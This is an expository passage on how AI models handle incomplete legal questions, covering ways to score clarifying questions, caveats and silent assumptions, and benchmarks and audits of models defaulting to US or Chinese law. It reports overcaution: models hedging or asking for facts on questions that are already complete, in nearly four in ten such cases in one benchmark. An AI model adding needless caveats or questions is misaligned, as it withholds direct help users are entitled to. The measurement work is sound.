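The most common complaint about questions is that they waste people's time, because even users for whom the obvious assumption was right have to answer them. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste time and mental effort, and suggests making an assumption the user can correct instead. Its release notes for March 2026 describe a model update, made in response to user feedback, that reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends. A company that hears regularly from annoyed users has a reason to make its models ask less, even when a question would prevent a serious mistake.

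Sometimes a system can't ask for the missing information because nobody is there to answer. In one example in the *Model Spec*, a developer wants code translated and wants only valid code in the output. A question about where the code will run would break the developer's program, so the model picks a common environment and names it in a comment, where anyone who reads the code later can see the assumption.

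Users may also not know the answer to the system's question. Suppose that half of them don't in the invented example, and that the system then assumes the most likely case without saying so. Asking now has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as answering silently from the start. The remedy is a better fallback, such as a conditional answer or advice that is safe in every case.

A system can also make its question easier to answer by asking for a fact the user can look up. Someone may not know whether their opponent in a lawsuit counts as a federal agency, but they can read the opponent's name on the judgment, and the system can work out the legal category from that.

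Emergencies are the strongest case against asking first. If a parent writes that a small child has swallowed some tablets, the type and number matter for treatment, but the advice to immediately contact emergency services or a poison centre doesn't depend on either. The reply should open with that advice, then ask for the details. OpenAI likewise wants models, where feasible, to ask questions while taking preliminary steps.

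Legal deadlines can create the same urgency. If the person who lost the federal case says the judgment came 29 days ago, the system should tell them to file by tomorrow. It can then ask who the other party was, in case that gives the person another month.

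## How is a response scored?

To compare systems, test writers can score each reply on whether it gives a definite answer, what it assumes, which missing facts it names, whether it is right for each kind of user, and whether the system's answer improves once someone supplies a missing fact. A poor reply can score well on any one of these measures, so most tests need more than one.

### Did the system hold back?

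The simplest score is a yes-or-no label for whether the model abstained. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied one to claims for unemployment benefit in Colorado in *Learning When Not to Decide*. They used the state's training material for officials to write claims that were clearly valid, clearly invalid, or impossible to decide without more facts. The right output for the third group was "inconclusive", which four AI platforms gave 15% of the time on average.

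Their definition of a gap is short. Let *R* be the legal requirements for benefit and *F* the facts in the claim. The gap is then

G = {r ∈ R : F does not satisfy r}

and the system should decide only when *G* is empty. Read literally, this would also send clearly invalid claims back for more facts, since those facts don't satisfy every requirement either. A scorer has to separate a requirement that the facts leave open from one that they rule out.

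Labeling a response only as answering or holding back doesn't show whether the system identified what was missing. "Consult a lawyer" counts as holding back even though it doesn't name the missing fact. A conditional answer such as "60 days if the other side was a federal agency, 30 if not" fits neither label, because it gives two definite deadlines without choosing between them.

### What did it assume?

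A finer label records how the reply dealt with the gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, a test built from Chinese civil judgments, sorted replies to incomplete legal consultations into four kinds. They ranked these from most to least responsible, and GPT-5.4's replies divided as follows:

| Kind of reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Says that the information is inadequate | 7.3% |
| Gives general advice for each possible case | 31.7% |
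| Gives general advice without mentioning the gap | 19.7% |
| Predicts the verdict | 41.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rarely tell users about the gap, but this finding depends on what counts as telling them. In one of their examples, a worker is owed wages and doesn't make clear whether the boss or a foreman employed him. The reply explains who would have to pay in each case and suggests suing both, which is useful advice and clearly shows what the outcome depends on. Counting replies like this as scope disclosure raises GPT-5.4's rate from 7% to 39%.

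*WildSEEK*, from August 2026, labels whether a reply assumes that the user is in the United States. When the question doesn't indicate a country, an LLM judge checks whether the reply presents American institutions, laws or sums as if they applied everywhere, such as the Internal Revenue Service, at-will employment or deposit insurance of $250,000. A reply that defaults to the United States without a caveat fails, while universal content, such as biology or mathematics, passes. For example, a reply that answered "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" with a list of US agencies failed.

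The failure rates on this criterion, in percent, were:

| Model | Factual questions | Factual, with web search | Analytical questions | Analytical, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2 | 9.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 9.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | – | 10.2 | – |

Across the first three models, 9.1% of replies failed without search and 13.1% with it. The paper reports a significant improvement from search for Gemini and no significant effect for the other two. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with search, but the paper's statistical test could detect only a fall in failures.

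These rates understate the problem for questions where the country matters, because they also cover questions such as "Foods high in protein", where a model is unlikely to assume American law. The criterion also passes replies that silently assume British law, and it would never fail a model that prominently told every user to check local rules. The human annotators found the label hard to apply. Before they discussed their disagreements, their kappa was only 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

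### Did it find the missing facts?

Some test writers list the missing elements in advance and check which ones the reply identifies. Precision, *P*, is the share of the elements flagged in the reply that really are missing. Recall, *R*, is the share of the missing elements that the reply flags. Two common scores combine them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F1 weights precision and recall equally, while F2 weights recall more heavily. *Thomson* uses F2 for its incomplete legal questions, including the one about the goat, where the jurisdiction and the owner are missing. The judge credits an element if the reply names it, asks about it or makes the answer conditional on it.

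Suppose the two missing elements are jurisdiction and ownership. One reply flags the state where the accident happened, the goat's name and the goat's colour. Only the first is a missing element, so the reply's precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2. Another reply lists eight standard categories of legal fact that are not specific to the case. Jurisdiction and ownership are among them, so its precision is 2/8 and its recall is 1.

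| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing element, two irrelevant facts | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Eight standard categories | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The reason is easier to see with counts. If a reply finds *t* missing elements, overlooks *m* and adds *e* unnecessary ones, then

F2 = 5t / (5t + 4m + e)

F2 counts one overlooked element as heavily as four unnecessary ones, so the first reply scores 5/11 and the second 10/16. There is a good argument for this weighting, since an overlooked fact can lose someone a case while an unnecessary question wastes a few seconds. But F2 alone can reward over-hedging. The second reply scores higher even though its list of eight categories would be the same for a different dispute, such as one about a fence, and doesn't tell the user which items matter.

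The list scores even higher when more elements are missing. With eight categories and *k* missing elements among them, it scores 5k/(4k + 8), which is 0.42 for one element, 0.75 for three and 0.94 for six. No model in *InsufficiencyBench* scored above 0.46. A strict judge might refuse credit for bare category names, so the list's actual score could be lower.

Switching to F1 wouldn't solve this, because the two replies about the goat would then tie. Neither score works on a complete question. When nothing is missing, a reply that flags anything gets zero, and the formula gives zero divided by zero for a reply that rightly flags nothing. *Thomson* avoids this problem by using only incomplete questions. Its 144 items appear to be the incomplete variants from InsufficiencyBench, which it cites, without the 58 complete questions that would have revealed a system that always hedges. *Thomson*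 also excludes replies for which the judge's output was unreadable. This could shift the average if those replies are unusually long or confused, so a test's results should include the number dropped.

Another way to stop a model from asking a checklist of questions is to limit how much it can ask. Li and colleagues let the model choose only one option. Zhang and colleagues allow two turns with one question in each, and count a consultation as a success if at least one question concerns the point in dispute and can be answered from the case facts. Even by this lenient standard, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in 26% of consultations.

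Noticing that information is missing also turned out to be a different skill from asking a useful question. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, was better than all five open-weight general models at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, but it asked useful questions less often than four of them.

### Is the answer right for each user?

A reply can name the right missing fact and still be wrong. For example, a model might tell someone who has lost a federal case that the deadline to appeal is "30 days if the other side was a federal agency, 60 if not". This reverses the two deadlines, but the reply would still get full marks for identifying the missing fact.

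To catch this, the scorer works out the correct answer for each plausible context *c* and compares it with what a user in that context would take from the reply. If f(q, c) is the correct answer and r(c) is the user's reading of the reply, the score is

(number of contexts in which r(c) = f(q, c)) / (number of contexts)

An answer that swaps the deadlines scores 0, and the correct conditional answer scores 1. An answer of only "30 days" scores 0.5 because it is right for people who sued a private company, so partial credit rewards an unstated assumption. If the model asks a question and stops, there is no answer to compare, and the scorer has to supply the missing fact before judging the response.

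Legal Research Bench, a test by the company Vals AI that *Thomson* describes, uses an all-or-nothing rule: a reply gets credit only if it passes every item on an expert's list. The reasoning is that a partly correct legal answer can sound right while leaving out something critical. The rule works well for a short list, such as two deadlines, but is harsh on long ones. A system that passes each item 90% of the time, independently, would get credit on only 39% of questions with nine items.

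*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, shows that scores on these measures can differ widely. Memos by one model, GLM-5.1, contained 77% of the facts that annotators had marked as important. The model scored only 0.50 for using the facts correctly, such as putting events on the right timeline, and 0.33 for resolving the legal issues.

### Does the missing fact improve the answer?

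The most direct way to test whether a question was worth asking is to check whether the answer improves afterwards. LexPilot has 432 pairs of complete and incomplete consultations, each based on a real judgment. A model predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim, first from the incomplete version alone, then after questioning a simulated user for up to three rounds, and finally from the complete version.

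The score is quadratic weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for chance agreement:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here *O* contains the observed count of each combination of prediction and verdict, *E* contains the counts expected by chance, and the weight wᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the two labels. Predicting "supported" for a dismissed claim therefore counts as four times as large an error as predicting "partly supported".

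| Model | Incomplete | After questions | Complete | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |

The last column is the gain from asking divided by the gain from having the complete version. Asking helped eight of the ten models tested, and the average gain across all ten was 0.041.

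Zhang and colleagues also prepared dialogues in which the model's questions either did or did not bring out the disputed facts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after useful questions, 0.431 with no questions, and 0.386 after questions that did not bring out the facts. The scores of the other two models in the table fell in the same order. This is a reason to penalise irrelevant questions, which can worsen the final answer as well as waste time.

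A better prediction doesn't show that the user learned what the answer depended on, because a model that asks nothing and guesses the verdict correctly gets full credit. The simulated user is also more cooperative than many real clients.

### Scoring the two versions together

The remedy for over-hedging is to include complete questions and make needless caveats count against the system. Let *dᵢ* be the share of incomplete versions on which the system discloses the missing element, and *d꜀* the share of complete versions on which it asks for facts or adds caveats anyway. The paired score is

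D = dᵢ − d꜀

| System | Incomplete versions | Complete versions | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hedges | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never hedges | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |

Model A looks much better than Model B on a test with only incomplete questions, but it hardly distinguishes them from complete ones. Statisticians judge medical tests by the same subtraction, called Youden's index (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), which gives a score of zero to a test that comes back positive for everyone.

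Ordinary accuracy is less reliable because it depends on the mix of questions. A system that called every question in InsufficiencyBench incomplete would be right on 144 of 202, or 71%. Real systems can also call too many questions incomplete. When Afane and colleagues used more elaborate prompts, the systems did better on claims that lacked facts but began to withhold decisions on clear ones, which an average over only the incomplete claims would have missed.

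The paired score can also hide how a system fails. A system with rates of 50% and 0% scores 0.50, and so does one with rates of 100% and 50%, but the first misleads half the people who ask incomplete questions, while the second bothers half the people who ask complete ones. Test writers should publish both rates next to the difference.

Another rule gives credit for a pair only when the system handles both versions correctly. If "correctly" means only hedging on the version that needs it and not on the other, this rule is no stricter than the paired score, D. Let *a* be the share of pairs with both halves right and *b* the share with both halves wrong. Pairs in which the system hedges twice, or not at all, cancel out in the subtraction, so D = *a* − *b*. The pair rule gives *a*, which can't be lower than D. Model B would get between 0.50 and 0.60, and a system that hedged at random half the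 time would get about 0.25, although its paired score would be zero.

The rule is stricter when the content must also be correct. For the redundancy question, the reply to the incomplete version must identify length of service, and the reply to the complete version must give seven weeks. A system that asks about service but then answers six weeks gets no credit for that pair. If Model B made such mistakes in a fifth of the pairs it otherwise handled well, its score would fall to between 0.40 and 0.48. This stricter score is closer to measuring what a user needs, but it can't replace the separate measures because it doesn't distinguish ignorance of the law from failure to notice missing information.

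### Weighting by harm

The paired score treats a silent assumption and a needless caveat as equally bad. To change that, a test writer can estimate the average harm per question. If a share *p* of questions is incomplete, and a silent assumption does *h* times as much harm as a needless caveat, the average is

p × h × (1 − dᵢ) + (1 − p) × d꜀

With *h* set at 10, an invented figure, the results depend heavily on how many questions are incomplete:

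| System | Half of questions incomplete | One in ten incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Always hedges | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Never hedges | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Model B | 2.05 | 0.49 |

Always hedging does the least harm when half the questions are incomplete, and Model A beats Model B, but Model B is best when only one question in ten is incomplete. A harm-weighted score can therefore reward over-hedging again, especially if incomplete questions are far more common in the test than in real use. The formula also assumes that people keep reading caveats however often they appear. If they stop, always hedging protects them much less than the table suggests.

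Weights can also apply to individual facts. *LeCoDe* (2025), a collection of 3,696 legal consultations, includes experts' ratings of how important each key fact is. With such weights, recall is the total weight of the missing elements a reply finds divided by the total weight of all the missing elements. If jurisdiction had a weight of 3 in the goat question and ownership a weight of 1, the reply that found only jurisdiction would have a recall of 0.75 instead of 0.50, and its F2 would rise from 0.45 to 0.60. However, a fact's importance to a case is only a rough guide to harm.

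### How precise is a score?

Questions made from the same original are not independent. If a system hasn't learned the British rules on notice, it will probably do badly on every version of the redundancy question. InsufficiencyBench's 144 incomplete variants come from only 58 originals, so they carry less information than 144 unrelated questions would.

A standard correction divides the number of items by

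1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of variants per original and *ρ* is the correlation between results on variants of the same question. With about 2.5 variants per original and a correlation of 0.5, the 144 items are worth about 83 independent ones. For a system that discloses the gap on 60% of them, the 95% interval widens from about 8 percentage points either side to about 11. If variants of the same question always gave the same result, it would be nearly 13.

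The bootstrap is more flexible. The analyst draws 58 originals at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every version of each one drawn, including the complete version. They calculate the paired score, repeat both steps several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two systems, they use the same draws for both and calculate the difference between their scores.

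Zhang and colleagues ran each model five times on the same questions and reported the standard deviation across runs. This measures how much a model's replies vary between runs, but not how much the score would change with a different set of 432 judgments. One judgment can also contain several claims, each of which counts equally in the verdict score, so an interval for that score should be calculated by resampling whole judgments.

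## Which country's rules does a model assume when none is named?

In 2024, researchers at The Open University put six questions of the kind its free law clinic receives to four chatbots. In their article, also carried by Stuff (2024), they reported that the first answers often relied on American law without making this clear. Six questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. In June 2026, Wang and Suresh published a much larger audit, which also tests whether the country a model assumes depends on the language of the question.

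### How the audit worked

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on topics such as income tax, unemployment insurance and patients' rights. They took out the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

Four of the seven models came from US companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 replies. The conditions differed in the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. The first condition had no added system prompt, the second had an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and the third had an instruction to give only the single best answer.

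A bilingual annotator read all of them without knowing which model had written which, and gave each reply one of six labels:

| Label | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| US | Uses American rules | Gives federal tax brackets and mentions the Internal Revenue Service |
| China | Uses Chinese rules | Refers to the State Council |
| Other | Uses the rules of one other place | Refers to HMRC, the British tax authority |
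| Multiple | Names two or more places and treats none as the main one | Gives both American and Chinese tax brackets |
| Generic | Stays so general that no country can be inferred | Says that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates |
| None | Refuses or goes off topic | |

Wang and Suresh had people label the replies because an LLM judge might share the national defaults of the models it grades. To check the labels, a second bilingual annotator independently labelled 150 replies, spread across every combination of model, language and system prompt. The two annotators agreed on 125 of them (83%), with a kappa of 0.78. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, and much better than *WildSEEK*'s annotators first reached on American defaults. Deciding which country a reply assumes is probably easier than deciding whether a caveat excuses the assumption.

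### What the models assumed

Pooling the seven models gives 420 replies per row, in percent:

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Other | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
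| Single answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

With no added system prompt, most replies to prompts in English compared countries or stayed general, and about a quarter used American rules. Half the replies to prompts in Chinese directly applied Chinese rules.

Telling the models to give a single answer tripled the American share in English but hardly changed the Chinese share in Chinese. Among the three Chinese-built models, the Chinese share fell from 61.7% to 46.1% as more of their replies became generic. The instruction therefore reveals an American default in English that is much less visible when the models are free to compare countries, whereas the Chinese default in Chinese is already visible without it.

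The single-answer condition also partly tests whether a model follows instructions. It rules out a conditional answer and discourages a question, so a model that complies can do little better than name the country its answer covers. A developer who wants short replies for a phone or a voice assistant could easily write a similar instruction without realising that it restricts answers in this way.

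### Measuring the effect of language

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language with two gaps:

China gap = share of Chinese-language replies using Chinese rules − share of English-language replies using Chinese rules

US gap = share of English-language replies using US rules − share of Chinese-language replies using US rules

For the US-built models with no added system prompt, 42.9% of Chinese-language replies and 0.4% of English-language replies used Chinese rules, a gap of 42.5 percentage points. The gap for US rules was 28.3 points. Both gaps would be zero if language made no difference. The 95% intervals, from a bootstrap that resampled whole models and prompts, are 17.1 to 65.0 points for Chinese rules and 17.1 to 40.4 points for US rules. They are wide because this group has only four models, which differ a good deal from one another.

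The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In all seven models, under all three system prompts, Chinese rules were more common in replies to questions in Chinese than in replies to questions in English, and the reverse was true of American rules. If the direction for each model were a coin toss, the chance of all seven coming out this way would be 1 in 128. The models aren't really independent, since two belong to the same family and all of them probably learned from overlapping web text, but the pattern clearly doesn't come from one odd model.

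The country a model assumes doesn't simply follow the developer's nationality either. Across the three conditions, Qwen3-8B used Chinese rules for 38% of the Chinese prompts and none of the English ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 used American rules for 43% of the English prompts and none of the Chinese ones.

### Other possible explanations

The wording of the prompts may partly explain the audit's high share of general and comparative replies. "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" reads like the title of an encyclopedia article, and a comparison of several countries is a good response to it. Someone who has just lost a job would ask how much they can claim and for how long, which calls for one country's rules. The audit's result may therefore not carry over to real requests for help.

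Real users also sometimes name the country. *WildSEEK* takes its questions from real conversations, including one about calculating VAT in the Philippines and one about a 17-year-old refusing treatment in the UK. GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English replies in Wang and Suresh's audit, but without web search it failed *WildSEEK*'s test for American defaults on only 3 to 5% of questions. The audit's figure includes the single-answer condition, and *WildSEEK*'s includes many questions for which the country doesn't matter. The rate for real questions where the country does matter could well lie between the two, but neither study measures it.

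Translation is another possible cause. The Chinese version of one prompt uses *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), which is also the name of a procedure under a Chinese statute. The English prompts have "labor unions" where a British writer would probably use "trade unions". Only a few of the 60 prompts have such obvious cues, so the cues are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Rerunning the English prompts with British spelling and vocabulary would be an easy way to check.

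Companies that serve models over the internet can add instructions that outside researchers never see, including ones about the user's likely location. Such instructions can't fully explain the general pattern, because it also appeared in three models that Wang and Suresh ran on their own computers, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. Llama used American rules for 49% of the English prompts and 2% of the Chinese ones.

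Wang and Suresh suggest that the cause lies in training. English phrases such as "income tax" may appear mostly alongside American institutions in the training text, and their Chinese equivalents alongside institutions in mainland China. The people who rate replies during later training may add to the American default. Both ideas are plausible, but Wang and Suresh acknowledge that their audit tested neither. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) offers some indirect support, finding that American English has an advantage at every stage from training data to generated text. That study is about dialect, however, and a model could use British spelling and still apply American law.

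### Assuming a country is not the same as hiding it

The six labels record which country's rules a reply uses, but not whether the reply tells the user. A reply that opens "In the United States" gets the same label as one that gives American rules as if they applied everywhere, although only the second is a silent assumption. The 74.5% is therefore an upper limit on the share of silent American answers in that condition, and the true figure could be much lower.

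A reply labelled generic, such as one that explains how unemployment insurance usually works, can't apply the wrong country's rules, but the user may never learn that the amount and duration depend on where they live. Replies that compare countries make that dependence much clearer. The audit has no separate label for replies that ask where the user lives, even though Wang and Suresh include asking among the responses they recommend, so it can't show how common those replies were.

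### Beyond English and Chinese

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. It collected the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country.

Some countries share an answer with the United States, so a match proves little by itself. Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age of 21 in their data. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtract the share of matches they would expect from the countries where each language is spoken:

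US bias = share of replies that include the US answer − expected share

Across the 11 languages other than English, the average was 24 percentage points (50% − 26%). Wang and Suresh found American rules in only about 1 to 2% of Chinese-language replies, but the two studies count different things. Wang and Suresh label the main country in a reply, while Mor-Lan and colleagues count every reply that gives the US answer as a valid option, even as one item in a list.

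In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. One reply to a Korean question about the user's international phone code said that it depended on location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Mor-Lan and colleagues count this as American "intrusion", but it is also a conditional answer that identifies exactly what is missing. In the clearest failures, 6.5% of replies, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, it answered a French question about "the constitution" with the date 1787. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that was right for the United States and some of the countries where people speak the language, but wrong for others. For example, when asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gave 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

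The three questions in the "law" category show a bias of only 5 points, but this is weak evidence that legal answers are safer. A yes-or-no question about pepper spray has the same answer in many countries, so the expected share of matches is already 54%. The drinking age and parental leave are also legal matters, but they are in a different category, where the bias was 30 points.

A model that infers the country from the language of a question can still choose the wrong one. Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with larger populations. In English, answers for the United States appeared too often, and answers for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia too rarely. In Spanish, answers for Bolivia and Honduras also appeared too rarely, so a Bolivian who asks in Spanish may get Mexico's answer.

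Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow users' requests. US bias was higher after tuning in every model family they compared. This fits Wang and Suresh's idea about later training. But the tuned models also listed more answers per question, and US bias rose most in the models that added the most answers. Some of the increase may therefore come from replies that cover more cases, which can help the user.

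An LLM judge did the counting and agreed with people on 92% of the 80 judgements they checked. It found no usable answer in 18% of replies, including refusals and hedged replies. These replies lower a model's bias score whether or not they mention the missing country. This study, Wang and Suresh's audit and *WildSEEK* do not cover models released from summer 2026 onwards.

### When the country is clear but the state is not

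An answer can also wrongly assume that one rule applies throughout a country. *EdgeJury* (2026), which describes a system of small models that review one another's drafts, gives the example of a question about whether it is legal to record a conversation without the other person's consent. A single model's answer was yes, as long as the user takes part in the conversation. That is the rule in many US states, but California, Florida and Illinois require everyone's consent. The combined system's answer was that it depends on jurisdiction, and it listed those three states.

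Even the better reply covers only American law. Someone in Germany would learn that state law matters in the United States but would learn nothing about German law. The example was chosen to illustrate the system's strengths, so it doesn't show how often either kind of reply occurs.

The same problem arises in the UK, where researchers at The Open University point out that rental law differs between England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Wang and Suresh's labels can't be used to detect a mistake at this level, because Californian and Texan rules both count as "US". The score for the goat question in *Thomson* can't isolate such mistakes either, because it combines jurisdiction with every other missing element.

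### Knowing the law and noticing the gap

A model may default to American rules because it lacks information about other countries' rules, or because it fails to detect that it has to choose a country. Naming the place in the question tests the first explanation separately. *Place Matters* (2025) does this for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. It names cities rather than countries because local rules can decide planning and traffic questions.

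*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of China, California and Germany to the same facts. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval. In California, the 16-year-old may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

The test has three tasks. A model first chooses the right conclusion for one named jurisdiction, then the right combination of conclusions for all three. In the last task, it gets a pool of conclusions and has to match each jurisdiction to its own. The percentages of correct answers were:

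| Model | One jurisdiction | Combination | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 |

All five models answer almost perfectly when the question names one jurisdiction, so they know more than American law, at least on these multiple-choice questions. The sharp drop in the last column is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6's separate scores for the three jurisdictions imply that it got all three wrong on most of the items it failed. That is odd for a model that almost always picked the right combination, and trouble with the answer format may explain some of these failures.

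If the weakness is real, it matters for conditional answers, because a reply that covers several countries has to match each rule to the right country. Wang and Suresh did not check whether the comparisons in their audit did this. A user who sees another country's rule listed under their own country's name has more reason to trust the mistake than a user whose answer names no country.

The *CrossLex* tasks don't test whether a model would account for a missing jurisdiction, because every question names one. The materials could be adapted to do so. Yang and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms to keep clues to any legal system out of their 385 sets of facts. A test writer could keep the sets for which China, California and Germany reach different conclusions, remove the jurisdiction from the question, and let the model reply in its own words. These replies could then be compared with the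 model's answers to the original questions. A model that answers correctly for all three jurisdictions when they are named, but gives only the Californian answer when none is named, has the legal knowledge but has failed to account for the missing information.

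## Does a model notice other missing facts in a legal question?

A user can name the right country and still leave out who the other party is, when something happened, or whether a court has already ruled. *InsufficiencyBench* (August 2026) tests whether models notice such gaps in questions from six areas of US law. *Thomson*, whose incomplete questions appear to be the same ones, lists seven areas: criminal law, tort, contracts, employment, commercial law, real property and defamation. The counts may differ because defamation is itself a tort.

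The missing elements in *InsufficiencyBench* fall into eight categories and three structures, named switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. On the most natural reading of the names, a switch selects between two rules, a gate decides whether a rule applies at all, and a fatal prerequisite ends the claim if the user doesn't meet it. These examples are invented:

| Structure | Question | Missing fact |
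|---|---|---|
| Switch | "A blogger published a false story about me. What do I have to prove?" | Whether the user is a public figure, who must prove that the blogger knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the risk |
| Gating | "I worked 55 hours last week. How much overtime pay does federal law give me?" | Whether the user is an employee, since the federal overtime rules don't cover independent contractors |
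| Fatal prerequisite | "A surgeon left a sponge inside me. How strong is my case?" | When this happened, since a court will normally dismiss the case if the time limit for suing has passed |

The line between the last two isn't sharp, but a contractor may still have a claim under the contract, while a patient who is out of time may have nothing. A good lawyer checks the time limit early because a late claim makes most other questions pointless. F2 doesn't reflect this if every missing element counts equally. Suppose the patient's question leaves out four facts, and a reply names three of them but not the date. If the reply includes no unnecessary items, it scores 0.79, even though it omits the one fact that could end the case.

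None of the ten models in *InsufficiencyBench* came near that score. The highest F2 was 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44, so a typical model found fewer than half of the missing elements. A model with both of those scores would have a precision of about 0.56, so nearly half of what it flagged would not be on the attorneys' list.

The results on complete questions showed that asking more would not have been enough to solve the problem. Some models hedged whether or not anything was missing, and others invented the missing fact and answered without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly. Because there were 58 complete questions, a single model's rate of needless hedging could be off by up to 13 percentage points either way, so the test shows this general pattern more reliably than it ranks the models.

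### Incomplete consultations in Chinese civil law

*LexPilot*, from October 2026, found a similar pattern in a different legal system. To check what people leave out, Zhang and colleagues first asked 16 students, eight of them studying law, to read 50 real civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. Each case depended on two disputed points, and experts had identified the most important fact for each point. Students without legal training left out at least one of these two facts in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for the law students, although their messages were about as long.

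Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4.2 to 7.3% of replies explicitly told the user that information was missing, while 34.4 to 41.3% predicted the verdict directly. If replies that discussed each possible case also count as disclosure, the rate rises to between 32 and 41%. An LLM judge assigned these labels, and people checked its labels on the main tasks but not on this one.

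In one of the failures, a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbour took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks, and the farmer asked whether he could sue for their value, 4,500 yuan. Kimi-K2.5 answered that he absolutely could. Its answer included no question about what the document said, although the document may have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

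The main dataset is based on 432 judgments, 12 for each of 36 common types of dispute. A language model wrote the complete and incomplete versions as conversations between a client and a lawyer. Both versions have the same number of turns, which makes them harder to tell apart by length. Two legal experts restored facts missing from the complete version and deleted leftover clues from the incomplete one.

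The first of three tasks is to decide whether the facts are sufficient. An instruction tells the model to predict the outcome if they are, and otherwise to ask about one missing point. The other two tasks, asking a useful question and predicting the verdict, supplied the scores discussed earlier. The results for six of the ten models on the first task allow a paired score:

| Model | Incomplete cases treated as incomplete | Complete cases treated as incomplete | Paired score |
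|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 39% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 39% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 38% | 0.41 |
| LegalOne-8B | 77% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72% | 52% | 0.20 |
| LawLLM-7B | 32% | 47% | −0.15 |

Even the best models asked for more information in nearly four out of ten cases where no facts were missing. Zhang and colleagues consider this safer than giving a premature verdict, which can mislead someone badly. LawLLM-7B, a small legal model, was more likely to report a gap when nothing was missing.

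Some of the questions counted as needless may have been reasonable. The complete versions contain the facts the court established, told from the plaintiff's side, and a careful lawyer might still want to know what evidence the defendant has. The true rate of over-hedging could therefore be lower than the rate in the table.

The three models from US companies were best at asking who was liable or who owned something, and worst at asking about amounts, such as the size of a loan. Zhang and colleagues suggest that amounts are harder because the figures are scattered through the conversation. The models also did worse on contract cases, which had more disputes about amounts.

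### Asking for a fact, recording it and using it

Dates and procedural history are often hard to use even when the client supplies them. *DLawBench*, from June 2026, gives the example of Huang, a factory worker who was injured on 17 July 2009. On 3 August the employer applied for official recognition of the injury. The next day, as Huang left hospital, Huang and the employer signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan. An assessment the following February found a lasting disability, for which the law provided much more compensation.

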